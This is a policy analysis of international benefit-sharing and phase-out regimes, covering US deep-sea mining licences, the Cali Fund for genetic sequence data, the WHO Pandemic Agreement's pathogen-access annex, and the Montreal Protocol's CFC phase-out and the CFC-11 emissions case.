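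The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the scheme, issued a rule in January 2026 that lets companies apply for exploration and mining rights together. TMC's new American subsidiary applied the next day. The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) reports that the company expanded its proposed mining area from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres, and that part of the expanded area overlaps with areas its Nauru and Tonga subsidiaries hold under contract from the Authority.

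Other companies followed. Alberts and Alegría found that American applications and licences in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone cover an area about half the size of what the international community has already designated for mining there. Some claims overlap sites that the Authority has reserved for developing countries. The parallel system protects those sites from other contractors, but it does not bind companies that do not apply to the Authority.

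NOAA's communications director told Alberts and Alegría that the agency considers seabed mining a freedom of the high seas, which any country may exercise with reasonable regard for the interests of others. The argument is respectable in treaty law because the United States never joined the convention. The Authority and the European Commission reject it. Many lawyers think the common heritage principle has become customary law, which can bind a country that has not signed a treaty. The United States voted for the principle in a 1970 General Assembly declaration, though it has long denied that the principle forbids mining. No court has settled the question.

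The practical risks may matter more to the companies. Members of the Authority have promised not to recognise mining claims made outside its system, so a buyer, bank or shipowner in a member country could face a lawsuit over nodules mined under an American licence. TMC's partner Allseas, which provides the mining ship, is based in Switzerland, which is a member. In the United States, conservation groups are already suing NOAA over its handling of one of TMC's applications. Coalter Lathrop, a maritime lawyer interviewed by Alberts and Alegría, expects a "total legal mess".

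Meanwhile, TMC is still using the Authority's system. After the technical commission singled out TMC's Nauru and Tonga subsidiaries for possible breaches of their contracts, both sued. On 18 July 2026 the Seabed Disputes Chamber, a court set up under the convention, unanimously ordered the Authority to give them information they had requested about the inquiries. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026) describes this as the chamber's first contentious case. The order protects the companies' right to answer the allegations and does not decide whether they broke their contracts. It also shows that the Authority is subject to a working court, which the biodiversity and biological weapons treaties lack.

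By late November 2026, nobody had started commercial seabed mining anywhere. A NOAA decision due by mid-December concerns certification, a step before the mining permit that confirms that The Metals Company and its plan meet the law's requirements, according to the company's *TMC Provides Third Quarter 2026 Corporate Update* (2026). Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) incorrectly describes it as a decision on the permit. The company expects the permit some time before it brings its equipment into service in late 2027.

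The US government has also awarded its first exploration leases for seabed minerals in American waters, where the common heritage principle does not apply. Tomassoni (2026), in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, reports that a company bid $6 million for 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre.

### Contracts for plants and microbes

States chose national ownership for genes. The Convention on Biological Diversity recognises each country's sovereign rights over the plants, animals and microbes within its borders, and requires those who use the genetic material of these organisms to share the benefits. The Nagoya Protocol, in force since 2014, sets out how this sharing works.

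Suppose a drug company wants to collect a soil fungus in a country that requires permission. It first needs that country's informed consent, and often the consent of the Indigenous people or local community that holds the resource. The parties then negotiate a contract, which might promise a share of royalties, training for local scientists or joint research. The company's home government is supposed to check that it has followed the rules.

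This gives the country of origin control, but every use needs its own negotiation. A firm that screens microbes from 30 countries may need 30 sets of contracts before it knows whether any of the microbes are useful, and most will not be. The country's income also depends on the company's ability to pay. In 2005 Ethiopia agreed to share its varieties of teff, a cereal, with a Dutch company that promised royalties. By the time the company went bankrupt in 2009, Ethiopia had received only a few thousand euros.

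Digital data made the problem much worse. A university can collect a microbe with permission, read its DNA and put the sequence in a public database. A company can then download the sequence, order a synthetic copy of one gene and use it to make an enzyme in yeast, without ever handling the original sample. The protocol's rules do not clearly cover this, so the company may have no duty to share benefits unless the original contract also covered the data. The same gap affects pathogen samples, which matter for vaccines.

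Tracing each sequence to its source is hardly practical. Asianet Newsable's *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments* (2026) reports that the three main public databases record 34 million downloads a year, and that only 16% of their sequences list a country of origin. A single product may also draw on thousands of sequences, each of which contributed almost nothing.

### What the Cali Fund asks for

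In November 2024 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, meeting in Cali, Colombia, gave up on tracing and agreed to ask companies for a share of their income. Their decision, *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024), applies to companies in industries that benefit from genetic data, such as pharmaceuticals, cosmetics, plant and animal breeding, biotechnology, and AI services that work with such data. Public databases, universities and public research institutes owe no money.

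A company should contribute if its three-year averages exceed at least two of these thresholds:

- total assets of $20 million
- sales of $50 million
- profit of $5 million

The suggested payment is 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue. A firm with revenue of $10 billion and profit of $1.5 billion would owe $15 million on the first basis or $10 million on the second. The decision does not specify who chooses the basis, but a company that can choose will pay the smaller sum. The two sums are equal when profit is 10% of revenue, and above that margin the revenue basis is cheaper. If the same firm's profit fell to $400 million, it would owe $4 million on the profit basis, and in a year with a loss it would owe nothing on that basis.

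In return, the company gets a certificate that it has met its obligations under the scheme for that year. At least half of the money should support needs that Indigenous peoples and local communities identify for themselves, but only "where appropriate" and subject to national law. The rest is mainly for conservation and scientific capacity in developing countries.

The decision says what companies "should" do and only invites governments to encourage them to do it. The rates are "indicative", and companies can ignore them without breaking a rule.

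### Ten thousand dollars

IDDRI, a Paris think tank, called the fund the most significant achievement of the Cali conference, and many people expected it to raise about $1 billion a year. In a 2026 study at the London School of Economics, Makowska-Curran identified 21,690 eligible companies in 100 countries. She estimated that they would pay $3.6 billion a year if all took part, and about $0.9 billion at the level of voluntary participation she considered realistic.

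The fund opened in February 2025 and received $1,000 that year, according to its official accounts (UNDP Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office, *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds*, 2026). The money came from TierraViva AI, a British start-up and the first company to pay. In its letter to the convention's secretariat, TierraViva AI (2025) pointed out that it was too small to meet the threshold, so it was not expected to pay under the decision. According to Asianet Newsable, five small companies had paid a total of $10,588 by 10 November 2026, which is about 0.001% of what the fund would receive in a year if its annual income were $1 billion.

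No large pharmaceutical, agricultural or biotechnology company has paid into the Cali Fund. The research group Zero Carbon Analytics calculated that the 15 largest drug companies would have paid $756 million on their 2025 results, according to UA.News' *Cali Fund receives $7,085 against $1bn target*. That is less than 0.5% of their combined profit of about $161 billion. Zero Carbon Analytics apparently assumed that very profitable companies would choose to pay based on revenue.

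The companies have several reasons to wait. Juliette Landry of IDDRI, quoted in The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?*, says a company may well ask why it should contribute when its competitors do not. Firms also fear paying twice, once to the fund and again to a country whose own law charges for genetic data. A certificate would protect them from the second charge only if national authorities accepted it. The drug industry's international federation adds that not every medicine depends on genetic data, although the suggested charge applies to a company's whole income.

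The last objection has some merit. If only 5% of the example firm's $10 billion revenue came from products that used genetic data, a $10 million payment would be 2% of those sales. A charge on particular products would be fairer, but someone would have to establish which products used the data, which the fund's designers had tried to avoid.

At Yerevan in October 2026, governments kept the suggested rates but postponed most other rules to their next conference, in Quito in 2028. The president's draft decision, also titled *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, proposed a new working group on the unsettled issues. It would have let the fund pay out money before Quito only if the fund reached $150 million, about 14,000 times what it held. The draft also proposed dividing the developing countries' half of the money among them, with 20% shared equally, 10% based on income and 70%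 based on an index of biodiversity.

### Genes from the high seas

National ownership cannot cover organisms from waters that belong to no country. The agreement on biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction, usually called BBNJ or the High Seas Treaty, has covered them since it took effect in January 2026. Researchers must report what they plan to collect, deposit samples and data where others can use them, and report later commercial use. The treaty also covers digital sequences. From the start, wealthy parties pay into a special fund an amount equal to half their contribution to the treaty's budget, so the first money comes from governments, whether or not a product reaches the market. The parties can later add other charges, such as payments on sales, by a three-quarters majority if they cannot reach consensus. According to allAfrica's *SA Risks Being Benched As World Decides Who Controls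 the High Seas* (2026), more than 100 countries had ratified the treaty by late November 2026, and its first conference opens in New York on 11 January 2027.

### A debt, a price or a deterrent

Supporters of these payments often see them as a matter of justice. In Common Dreams' *Global Summit Ends Without Securing Finance Commitments Needed to Protect Biodiversity*, Vishaish Uppal of WWF-India argues that companies profit from nature without sharing the benefits with the communities that look after it. This argument is persuasive when a company has earned money because a community protected a forest or shared its knowledge of a plant. It is harder to apply to a public database, where one sequence adds little and much of the data comes from species in rich countries. The Yerevan draft would have distributed most of the money for countries according to their biodiversity, whether or not anyone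 had used their sequences. That is a sensible way to fund conservation, but it no longer compensates countries for specific uses of their sequences.

Others see the payment as the price of access. In return, a seabed contractor gets an exclusive right to a site, which 171 other countries have promised to respect. The Authority can charge for that right because it can refuse to grant it. An American permit weakens the Authority's position by giving the company another way to get the same nodules. The Cali Fund's position is weaker still, because companies can download the data whether or not they pay. Its certificate would become more valuable if many countries started charging for genetic data under their own laws, but companies and researchers would then face the separate national demands that the fund was supposed to prevent.

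The fear that payments deter research is reasonable for Nagoya contracts, where a scientist may spend months getting permission for a study with no commercial purpose. It is much less convincing for the Cali Fund, which exempts universities. Large drug companies often spend 15% or more of their revenue on research, so a payment of 0.1% of revenue would be less than 1% of their research budgets. Seabed royalties could make some mines unprofitable, but governments that doubt the mines are safe are unlikely to regret this.

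The complaint that levies bring in little has been correct so far. The seabed has produced no royalties in the three decades since the Authority opened, because nobody has mined it, and the Cali Fund has collected almost nothing. The Cali Fund's rates are probably not the reason, since Makowska-Curran's estimates suggest that they would raise billions if companies paid. A government with a large drug market could remove the advantage of not paying by requiring every company, foreign or domestic, to have a Cali certificate before selling medicines there. But Pakhi Das, a policy adviser at the charity Plant-for-the-Planet, told The Straits Times that no country has or is discussing a law that encourages contributions.

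## The Pandemic Agreement: pathogen samples in exchange for vaccines

Companies have little reason to pay into the Cali Fund when they can download genetic data for free. Governments negotiating at WHO face the same problem with viruses and bacteria, but the countries that supply the samples mostly want vaccines in return.

In early 2007 Indonesia announced that it had stopped sending WHO samples of H5N1 bird flu, which was killing more people there than in any other country. Until then, countries had sent flu viruses free of charge to a WHO network of laboratories, which passed them on to vaccine makers. Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. In a pandemic, richer countries would probably have bought up the supply. As critics pointed out, withholding samples endangered everyone, Indonesians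 included, because scientists could no longer track how the virus was changing. But the refusal gave Indonesia leverage, and within months WHO's members agreed to negotiate new rules.

COVID-19 gave many more countries the same grievance. In January 2021 WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told its board that 49 richer countries had administered more than 39 million vaccine doses, while one of the poorest countries had administered only 25 doses. By the end of that year about three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received a dose, compared with roughly one in ten in low-income countries. COVAX, the international scheme for buying and sharing vaccines, had planned to supply 2 billion doses in 2021 but shipped less than half. South Africa, which had hosted trials of the AstraZeneca vaccine, paid more than twice the European price for it. When South African scientists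 quickly published their data on the Omicron variant in November 2021, other governments responded by banning flights.

### The influenza contracts

The talks that followed Indonesia's refusal ended in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework. A vaccine maker that wants virus samples from WHO's network must sign a contract and choose at least two commitments from a list. The options are donating at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine production, reserving at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices, making similar promises about antiviral drugs, and licensing its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. Companies that use the network also pay a yearly contribution towards preparedness.

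According to *15 years of PIP implementation*, companies have paid $350 million, which has supported 86 countries. WHO has signed more than 100 contracts and secured about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, along with antiviral drugs and 250,000 diagnostic kits. Most of the contracts are with universities and research institutes, so the vaccine share depends on a fairly small number of companies.

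There has been no influenza pandemic since 2011, so nobody knows whether the companies would deliver on time. The framework covers only influenza, and companies must sign when they receive a physical sample. A company that builds its vaccine from a downloaded sequence can therefore argue that it owes nothing.

### One dose in five

The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's members, adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. It was WHO's second treaty of its kind, after one on tobacco in 2003, according to the BBC's *WHO agrees legally binding pandemic treaty*.

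Article 12 sets up a system for pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). In the text published by The World and Japan Database (2025), each "participating manufacturer" signs a binding contract with WHO. In a pandemic emergency, the company must give WHO rapid access to part of its real-time production of vaccines, treatments and tests for the disease, with a target of 20%. It must donate at least 10% of production and reserve the rest of WHO's share for WHO to buy at affordable prices. The products go where the health risk and need are greatest, with particular attention to developing countries.

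If participating manufacturers make 500 million doses a month, WHO's target is 100 million (20%), at least 50 million of them free. Only the 50 million free doses are a firm minimum, because Article 12 allows "flexibility" on the doses for sale, depending on each manufacturer's nature and capacity. Under the influenza contracts, WHO would get about 11%, or 55 million.

Manufacturers made roughly 11 billion COVID-19 vaccine doses in 2021. If all of them had taken part, a 20% share would have been 2.2 billion doses, more than COVAX had hoped for and over twice what it shipped. Because the share is "real-time", WHO would get its part of each month's output, whereas in 2021 many poor countries received leftover doses close to their expiry date.

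A government can keep doses that a company has contracted to supply elsewhere. India halted most vaccine exports in spring 2021, and COVAX lost its main supplier for months. The agreement requires the PABS rules to make exports easier, but on emergency trade restrictions the parties only "recognize the importance" of keeping them targeted and temporary. Rich countries have also reserved production for themselves. Reuters' *EU secures vaccine deals with Pfizer, and others for future pandemic* describes contracts for capacity to make up to 325 million doses a year. If all of a factory's output is promised to Europe, WHO cannot also receive a fifth of it, so the two sets of contracts would have to avoid committing the same doses twice.

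Checking compliance would mostly mean checking the companies. The committee that reviews how countries carry out the agreement must be "non-punitive" and can only make recommendations, and arbitration between countries requires both sides' consent. WHO could try to enforce a contract against a company, but would need reliable figures on the company's production.

### A treaty that nobody can sign

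No country has signed the Pandemic Agreement, because Article 31 allows signatures only after the Assembly has adopted an annex with the detailed PABS rules. The Geneva Graduate Institute's *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2026) calls this condition uncommon in international law. Negotiators had agreed on the principle of exchanging pathogen samples for vaccines but not on how the exchange would work, and they wanted to secure that agreement before support faded.

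Under this arrangement, countries with outbreaks need not promise to share pathogens before they know what they will get in return, and countries with drug companies need not ratify an open-ended obligation. All parts of the PABS system must also start at the same time. However, the less disputed chapters, on prevention, health workers and supply chains, are delayed as well. In the resolution adopting the agreement, WHO (2025) urged countries to act on it voluntarily if a pandemic begins before it takes effect, but voluntary action produced the shortfall during COVID-19.

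A working group open to all members began drafting the annex in July 2025, with a deadline of May 2026. On 1 May WHO (2026) announced that countries needed more time. The Assembly gave them up to one more year and told them to develop legally binding contracts, a priority for developing countries. According to Health Policy Watch's *Despite Delays, Negotiations Over Critical PABS Annex to WHO Pandemic Treaty* (2026), the draft then contained almost no agreed text, although negotiators understood the laboratories and databases much better than they had a year earlier.

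The main industrial countries were slow to share their design. Health Policy Watch's *Developed Countries Propose Hybrid Model Ahead of Pandemic Agreement Talks* quotes a Pakistani negotiator who said he had heard rumours of it for two meetings before someone "took pity on us and presented it". The Africa Group presented a rival design in July. Negotiators moved closer on several points in the September round but did not reach consensus.

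The ninth round ended on 13 November 2026, again without a finished text. WHO and the people chairing the talks, who have an interest in sounding hopeful, reported "significant progress" on sharing benefits within a legally binding system and on the role of laboratories, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). Negotiators will meet again in January, February and March, and their target is now the Assembly of May 2027.

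Even then, the agreement would take effect only 30 days after the sixtieth ratification. WHO's tobacco treaty, which needed 40 ratifications, took effect 21 months after its adoption. At that pace, the Pandemic Agreement would take effect in early 2029.

The Assembly can adopt treaties by a two-thirds vote, but outvoting the industrial countries would achieve little, because they could decline to ratify and the system needs the manufacturers on their territory.

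### Where the sequences are kept

A pathogen's genetic sequence, like other genetic data, is much harder to control than a physical sample. The genome of the COVID-19 virus is about 30,000 letters long, short enough to send by email.

The Africa Group wants a "federated" system in which countries or regions keep the data on their own servers. According to *Pandemic Talks* (Cullinan, 2026), a user would register once with a central catalogue, which would send each request to the right server. The analysis would run there, and only the results would leave. A manufacturer would first have to accept the data owner's terms and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO.

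The EU backs a "hybrid" system in which countries would share physical samples through WHO-coordinated laboratories but could choose how to share the sequences. *PABS hybrid landing zone* (2026), the slides for the proposal, lists three options under common rules. Under the proposal, no country would have to share openly. Users would have binding obligations that vary with the type of user and the kind of emergency.

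The best evidence for open data comes from January 2020, when Chinese scientists put the new coronavirus genome in a public database and vaccine developers started work almost at once. "It worked incredibly well," says David Reddy, head of the drug industry's international federation, in KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* Scientists also worry about restrictions for reasons unrelated to profit. To learn how a virus enters human cells, for example, researchers have to combine its sequence with data on human proteins, and closed systems slow this work.

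The Africa Group answers that a European network already works in a similar way across 22 countries and can respond to queries in 5 to 30 minutes. That would be fast enough for many purposes, but it is less clear that such a system could cope with a new virus. Thousands of researchers would want to compare every sequence with every other, and some of the servers would be in countries struggling with the outbreak.

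A country's control over the data would also weaken as a disease spread. By the end of January 2020, laboratories in several countries had sequenced the coronavirus from their own patients. Pakistan replies that "availability somewhere" does not amount to lawful and traceable access (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). This is a good argument for tracking how companies use sequences, and negotiators broadly accept that each sequence should carry a permanent identifier. But a country whose virus sequences are already in other countries' databases has still lost its bargaining power.

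The hybrid model has a related weakness in that the most permissive country decides for the others, as in the unilateralist's curse. No country has to share openly, but a company can use the data from any country that does. If a virus reaches five countries and each has an independent 30% chance of choosing open access, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%.

Scientists already share pathogen sequences on different terms. During outbreaks in 2026, researchers in Switzerland published a hantavirus sequence on the Pathoplexus database without restrictions, while researchers from Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo used the same database but limited the use of their Ebola sequences. Adam Strobeyko of the Geneva Graduate Institute, writing in Health Policy Watch, concludes that no single model can be imposed on all the world's databases. If he is right, a workable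 annex will have to allow some open data and bind the companies that use it by other means.

### Before the data or before the sale

Article 12 already requires contracts, so the dispute is over who must sign one and when. In December 2025 more than 80 developing countries, led by the Africa Group and the 33-member Group for Equity, submitted standard contracts that companies would have to sign before getting access. These countries also want manufacturers to pay a subscription.

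The legal case for this rests on Article 12's phrase "on an equal footing", which applies to sharing pathogens and sharing benefits. South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, argues in *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026) that the annex cannot bind states to share while users remain free to opt out. Article 12 supports the broad point, but it does not require every user to sign before seeing a sequence. It also requires the system to address open access to data.

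Americo Zampetti, the EU's chief negotiator, objects to what he calls a "transactional approach" and complains that an ideologically driven annex is holding up the whole agreement (Cullinan 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*). Industrial countries point out that they have already accepted the 20% target, and argue that conditions on data would slow science when speed matters most. Indonesia, speaking for the Group for Equity, replies, "There is nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to" (Cullinan 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). This is hard to dispute, since the EU signed its own advance contracts with vaccine makers for the same reason.

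The drug industry says it is willing to share products but wants to keep that promise separate from access to pathogens. In 2022 its federation offered to reserve part of real-time production for poorer countries if rich governments helped pay and the receiving countries could deliver the doses. Developing countries reply that the offer is not binding. Reddy's example from 2020 also supports only half of the exchange, since open data helped companies invent vaccines quickly but did not help distribute them.

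Knowledge Ecology International, a non-profit that works on access to medicines, proposes leaving the data open and having governments require any company that wants to register or sell a pandemic product to show that it has a contract with WHO. Sangeeta Shashikant of Third World Network, which advises developing countries, told NPR that this gives up those countries' advantage, because if WHO has to chase a company five years later, "they can just say no".

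The proposal partly answers this, because a company that refused would lose the right to sell in the countries that took part. A company could ignore the rule if only poor countries applied it, but not if the EU did. Regulators would also hesitate to reject a vaccine during a pandemic over a missing contract, so companies would have to sign beforehand, perhaps as a condition for licensing their other vaccines. With EU participation and early signing, this is probably the most promising compromise, since it works however a company obtained the sequence. It would also cover companies that the present text might miss. Article 12 leaves the annex to define a "participating manufacturer", and if the term only covers companies that have asked WHO for data or samples, those with another source can stay out.

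### Outbreaks that never become pandemics

The 20% target applies only in a pandemic emergency, the highest level of alarm under WHO's rules. To qualify, a disease must be spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and disrupting societies, or be at high risk of doing so, and it must require a joint international response. Many outbreaks, including most Ebola outbreaks, probably would not qualify. Article 12 sets no percentage for the next level down, a public health emergency of international concern, and requires only "options" for access to vaccines, treatments and tests.

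Countries with frequent outbreaks would therefore share samples often but might receive the guaranteed doses only once in a generation. A delegate quoted in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan 2026, Third World Network) says developing countries will not accept a duty to share while others refuse benefits at the early stages. The EU has begun to accept some structured sharing during international emergencies, according to Health Policy Watch. That seems a reasonable compromise, because outbreaks on this scale usually need far fewer doses than a pandemic. But companies have little commercial reason to make vaccines for these outbreaks, and if they make none, a percentage of production provides no doses.

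Negotiators also disagree about which pathogens the system should cover. A broader definition creates more duties to share. They are moving towards combining a list of known pathogens with criteria for new ones. Most industrial countries want the definition to say "including" these, which leaves room for others, while many developing countries prefer "comprised of", which would exclude others.

Many countries, especially industrial ones, want governments to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying such a pathogen. Others want to assess the risk first, arguing that a new virus found in a remote animal population may not threaten anyone yet. A short deadline makes more sense for a virus found in a patient than for one found in a bat cave, and the annex could treat the two differently.

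### Licences and know-how

Donated doses leave a country dependent on foreign manufacturers, so developing countries also want to make their own vaccines. Technology transfer was the last dispute in the 2025 talks, according to the Geneva Graduate Institute's *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025). Some countries wanted it to be strictly voluntary, while others wanted stronger obligations. The final text describes transfer "as mutually agreed", which a footnote defines as willingly undertaken. Article 12 also requires contracts to include options for licensing manufacturers in developing countries.

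The Africa Group and its allies want the annex to make licences and transfers mandatory for pandemic products. Companies argue that forced licences would weaken the incentive to invest in risky research. This argument is more convincing for products a company financed itself than for COVID-19 vaccines, where governments paid for much of the research and bought the doses in advance.

Besides a licence, a factory also needs trained staff, equipment and technical details that patents leave out. An mRNA vaccine programme set up in 2021 has tried to provide these. Its South African centre made its own version of Moderna's vaccine from public information, without the company's help, and Medicines Patent Pool (2025) reports that the programme has grown to 16 manufacturers on four continents. To keep running between pandemics, a factory needs orders for ordinary vaccines, which the annex cannot guarantee.

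Money is the least developed part of the talks. Article 12 calls for annual payments. Some countries think these should cover only the cost of running the system, while others want them to rise with the commercial value of the products. The influenza framework is closer to the first approach, and it has collected money steadily, unlike the Cali Fund.

### Manufacturers outside the system

President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. American negotiators missed the final talks on the agreement and have taken no part in those on the annex. Article 22 of the agreement explicitly denies WHO the power to impose lockdowns or vaccination, though opponents often warn that the agreement would grant it.

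The United States is home to Pfizer, Moderna and several other large producers of vaccines and treatments. WHO's contracts would be with companies, so an American company could still sign one. Pfizer also made many of its COVID-19 doses in Belgium, where European rules apply. But the US government has no duty to encourage companies to sign or to let them export their doses. Nobody can know who will make the next vaccine, but as an illustration, if companies making 40% of the 500 million monthly doses did not sign, WHO's target would fall from 100 million to 60 million, and the guaranteed donation from 50 million to 30 million.

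The United States is also arranging its own access to pathogens. By late April 2026 it had signed nearly three dozen bilateral agreements under which countries would share samples and data in return for health aid. Suerie Moon of the Geneva Graduate Institute compares these agreements to termites in the wood of a house still under construction. A government that needs money for its clinics now has good reason to accept such a deal, whatever the annex may later offer. If American agencies then pass the samples to companies that have no contract with WHO, those companies can develop a vaccine without owing the country of origin any doses.

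## Ozone-depleting chemicals: a phase-out that worked, and what studies of treaties find

The Pandemic Agreement has no signatures yet, but every country belongs to the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Countries have phased out 99% of these chemicals, according to EIA's *International regulation of ozone and climate under the Montreal Protocol*. EIA is a campaign group, but other counts differ from its figure by only about a percentage point. The protocol is the clearest case of states agreeing to give up a useful civilian technology and then doing it.

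The best-known ozone-depleting chemicals are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays and form the bubbles in insulating foam. They are cheap, hardly toxic and very stable. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that, because CFCs are so stable, they last long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica.

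### Modest cuts, tightened later

The first targets were too weak to save the ozone layer. Industrial countries had to freeze their use of the main CFCs at the 1986 level and halve it by 1998, while chlorine kept building up in the atmosphere. But the drafters expected to revise the targets and included a fast procedure for doing so, called an adjustment.

The parties first try to agree on an adjustment by consensus. If that fails, they can adopt it by a two-thirds vote, which under the current rule must include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others voting. The clause quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* makes the adjustment binding on all parties, including those that voted against it, normally six months after they receive official notice. National parliaments don't have to ratify the adjustment.

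| Meeting | Limit on the main CFCs in industrial countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Half the 1986 level by 1998 |
| London, 1990 | Zero by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Zero by 1996 |

The London adjustments, adopted on 29 June 1990, took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). At the same meeting, the parties agreed an amendment that brought new chemicals under the treaty. Because amendments need ratification, this one did not take effect until August 1992. In practice the parties have settled adjustments by consensus, but a government that knows the others can outvote it has little to gain by holding out.

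A ban on trade with non-parties gave countries a reason to join the treaty. Parties stopped importing CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993, and later extended the import ban to products such as refrigerators. The ban also kept manufacturers from moving to a country outside the treaty and selling back to parties. Each new member strengthened the ban, because non-parties then had fewer countries to trade with.

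The parties can exempt a use from the phase-out deadline if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and no feasible alternative exists. Asthma inhalers were the main example for CFCs. For methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill soil pests, the parties adopted a looser test that also takes market disruption into account. American strawberry and tomato growers benefited from it, and in 2005, when industrial countries were supposed to stop, the United States still had permission to use more than a third of the amount it used in 1991. *Critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* (Gareau 2010) contrasts this delay with the quick end of CFCs. The same treaty covered both chemicals, so its design cannot explain all of the success with CFCs.

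Panels of scientists and engineers report to the parties at least every four years on the state of the ozone layer and on substitutes. Many of the engineers work for companies that make or use the chemicals. This creates a conflict of interest, but those companies also know best whether a new refrigerant will ruin a compressor.

### Paying the extra cost

The 1987 Montreal Protocol gave developing countries with low CFC use ten more years to comply. China and India, where most families did not yet own a refrigerator, wanted money as well. The London meeting created a Multilateral Fund, which industrial countries financed, and China and India then joined the protocol.

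The Fund pays only the "agreed incremental costs" of conversion, meaning the extra costs a factory has because it converts. Suppose a refrigerator maker needs $2 million of new equipment to stop using CFCs and will save $500,000 on running costs. Its incremental cost is $1.5 million. If a company from an industrial country owns 20% of the factory, the Fund subtracts that share and pays $1.2 million.

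Seven developing and seven industrial countries sit on the committee that approves the projects, according to IGSD's *Replenishment Report* (2023). This means neither side can spend the money without some support from the other, which is unusual for an aid fund.

According to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*, countries pledged $5.14 billion between 1991 and 2025, or about $147 million a year, and the Fund paid out $3.9 billion of it. By June 2026, the Fund had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries. It reports an end to 510,094 tonnes of production and consumption, weighted by how much ozone each chemical destroys. Dividing the $3.9 billion by this total gives roughly $7,600 a tonne, or a little less without the money now going to other chemicals.

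Because CFCs strongly warm the climate, the Fund also claims to have prevented greenhouse gas emissions at a cost of $0.07 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. This figure seems to divide the Fund's spending by all the emissions that developing countries avoided, including those they might have avoided without the Fund.

Many factories switched to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate. In 2016 the parties agreed to phase these down in the Kigali Amendment. By April 2026, 125 of the 144 developing countries had ratified it, according to the *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) by TEAP, the protocol's technology and economics panel. TEAP estimates that the Fund will need between $1.28 billion and $1.76 billion for 2027–2029, compared with a budget of $965 million for the previous three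 years. More than half would go to work on HFCs.

### A gas that should have been disappearing

Governments report their own production under the protocol, and by 2010 they were reporting almost none of CFC-11, which foam makers had used heavily. But in 2018 scientists announced that the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere had been falling more slowly since about 2013, although it should have been falling faster.

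Emissions follow from a simple balance:

emissions = amount destroyed in the atmosphere − fall in the amount present

The atmosphere destroys about 1.9% of its CFC-11 each year. In 2019 it held roughly 5.4 million tonnes, and that amount fell by only 1.0%, so emissions must have replaced the other 0.9%, or about 50,000 tonnes. The scientists' estimate, which corrects for yearly changes in how fast the gas breaks down, was 52,000 tonnes. Some of these emissions were legal, because old foam and cooling equipment leak for decades.

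To find the source, researchers used stations in South Korea and Japan that measure pollution arriving on the wind, and traced it back with weather models. Much of it came from the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature's 18 February 2021* (2021), from the US ocean and atmosphere agency, gives these estimates in thousands of tonnes a year:

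| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| Peak years, from 2014 | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Eastern China accounted for about half of the rise in CFC-11 emissions and 60% (±30 percentage points) of the later fall. Emissions of two related chemicals rose and fell at the same time, which suggests that factories were making new CFC-11 and not just releasing old stocks. Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* reports that the Chinese government cracked down on production after the findings. The other parties imposed no penalty on China.

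This was a success for verification, and unlike nuclear inspectors, the scientists did not have to enter anyone's factory. But it took about five years to notice the problem, and nobody has identified where the rest of the extra emissions came from, because large parts of the world have no suitable stations. NOAA could not rule out that some illegal production continued in 2019. By 2026, ten locations had been selected for pilot monitoring projects, but TEAP was still working out how to pay for them. The method also depends on CFC-11 having no natural source and lasting for decades in the air. Most technologies, including AI model training, leave no comparable evidence.

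### Why states gave up CFCs

Few companies made CFCs. When the industry set up a joint research programme in 1972, 19 companies joined. Governments could negotiate with nearly all the producers, and a handful of regulators could monitor them. Frontier AI and mirror life are similar for now, but embryo editing needs little more than a fertility clinic. The Chinese case shows that the number of producers may not stay small. Once the big companies had left, small factories could make CFC-11 cheaply for foam makers who wanted to save money.

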